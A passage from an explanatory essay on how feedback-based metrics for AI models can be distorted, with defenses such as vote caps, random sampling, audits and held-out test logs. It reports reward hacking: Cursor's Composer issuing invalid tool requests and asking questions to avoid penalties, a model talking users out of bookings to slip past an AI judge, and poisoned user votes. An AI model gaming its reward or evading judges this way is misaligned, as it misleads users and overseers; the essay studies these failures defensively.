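A developer can also lower the deviation rate without improving the model. Suppose that 900 experienced users and 100 beginners each receive one answer. If 5% of the experienced users and 40% of the beginners correct theirs, the overall rate is 8.5%. If the developer stops serving beginners, the rate falls to 5%, although the model is no better for anyone. The developer could also lower the rate by counting only thumbs-down votes, or by making users fill in a long form to report an error.

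Leaving failures out of the record can accidentally distort the signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools and trains its Composer model on users' reactions. The team originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these examples never counted against it.

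Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, so they changed the reward. They also began counting broken requests as failures. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' tests of AI agents give no reward for work that lacks the required files in a valid format.

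Making corrections harder can have a legitimate purpose. The child-maltreatment hotline's rule requiring supervisor approval for overrides may prevent careless decisions, but it also discourages overrides that could reveal a wrong score. A developer could deliberately hide failures, and a deviation rate alone can't rule that out. Neither the hotline nor Cursor is an example of this.

Outsiders can judge a rate better if the developer also reports who used the system, which cases it excluded and how users could object. In the example with beginners, separate rates for the two groups would show that neither had improved.

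### Defenses and their costs

Limiting each user's influence is a simple defense against false corrections. In the vaccine example, counting at most one objection per account lowers the inflated rate from 24% to about 6% (25 of 405 accounts). But an attacker who opened 100 accounts could still raise it to 24%. The results of *LLM Hypnosis* suggest that keeping an attacker's share of the data small may not be enough, so companies should also limit the number of votes from each user. With a limit of five votes per account on a subject, 100 poisoned votes would require 20 accounts. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such a limit. It would also discard feedback from experts who correct a model often.

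Developers can also limit attackers' influence by asking randomly chosen users for feedback instead of waiting for volunteers. At Meta, only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Suppose 100,000 people each receive one message, and 100 of them are attackers who always vote. If honest users vote at a rate of 0.1%, they cast about 100 votes, so attackers cast about half of the total. If the company instead asks 1,000 people at random, only about one will be an attacker. Even if just 10% of the honest users reply, attackers will supply only about 1% of the answers.

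The evidence for random requests for feedback is indirect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferences for agreement varied with who gave feedback and how, and they suggest using more representative groups. *CharacterFlywheel* found that users typically vote at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Asking at random moments would reduce this bias, but it interrupts people, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Random requests also can't reveal failures that users don't know about, such as a booking that never went through.

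For such failures, developers need to check a sample of conversations, including ones without complaints, against an arbiter such as the airline's booking records. If a model misleads users in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one case. If it misleads them in 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, and the sample would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance. These checks take expert time, and questions of taste may have no arbiter.

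AI judges are cheaper but less reliable. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced harmful behavior but didn't eliminate it. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. Adding general safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

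Finally, developers can keep some logs out of training and use them only for testing. *CharacterFlywheel* shows why this isn't enough if the same reward model guides the training and scores the test. The developers kept test conversations separate from training conversations. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, which looked like a large improvement. One trained on internal conversations scored them higher in only 43.7%. In a live trial, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

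The developers now treat a large gap between the two scores, or a score above 65%, as a warning. This is good evidence for using a second, independent score, although it comes mainly from one failed version and the developers wanted engagement rather than accuracy. Reserving logs for testing leaves less data for training, and the protection weakens if developers repeatedly use the same logs to choose the best version. They should split the logs by user, because otherwise one attacker's false corrections could end up in both the training data and the test.

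Measuring several kinds of behavior makes manipulation easier to notice. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single positive reaction, partly to diagnose this kind of gaming. Cursor tracks both dissatisfied replies and whether users keep the code that Composer writes. In a live test of one update, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and the measure of code kept rose by 2.28%. If dissatisfied replies had fallen while users kept less of the code, the developers would have had reason to suspect that the model was only getting better at avoiding such replies.
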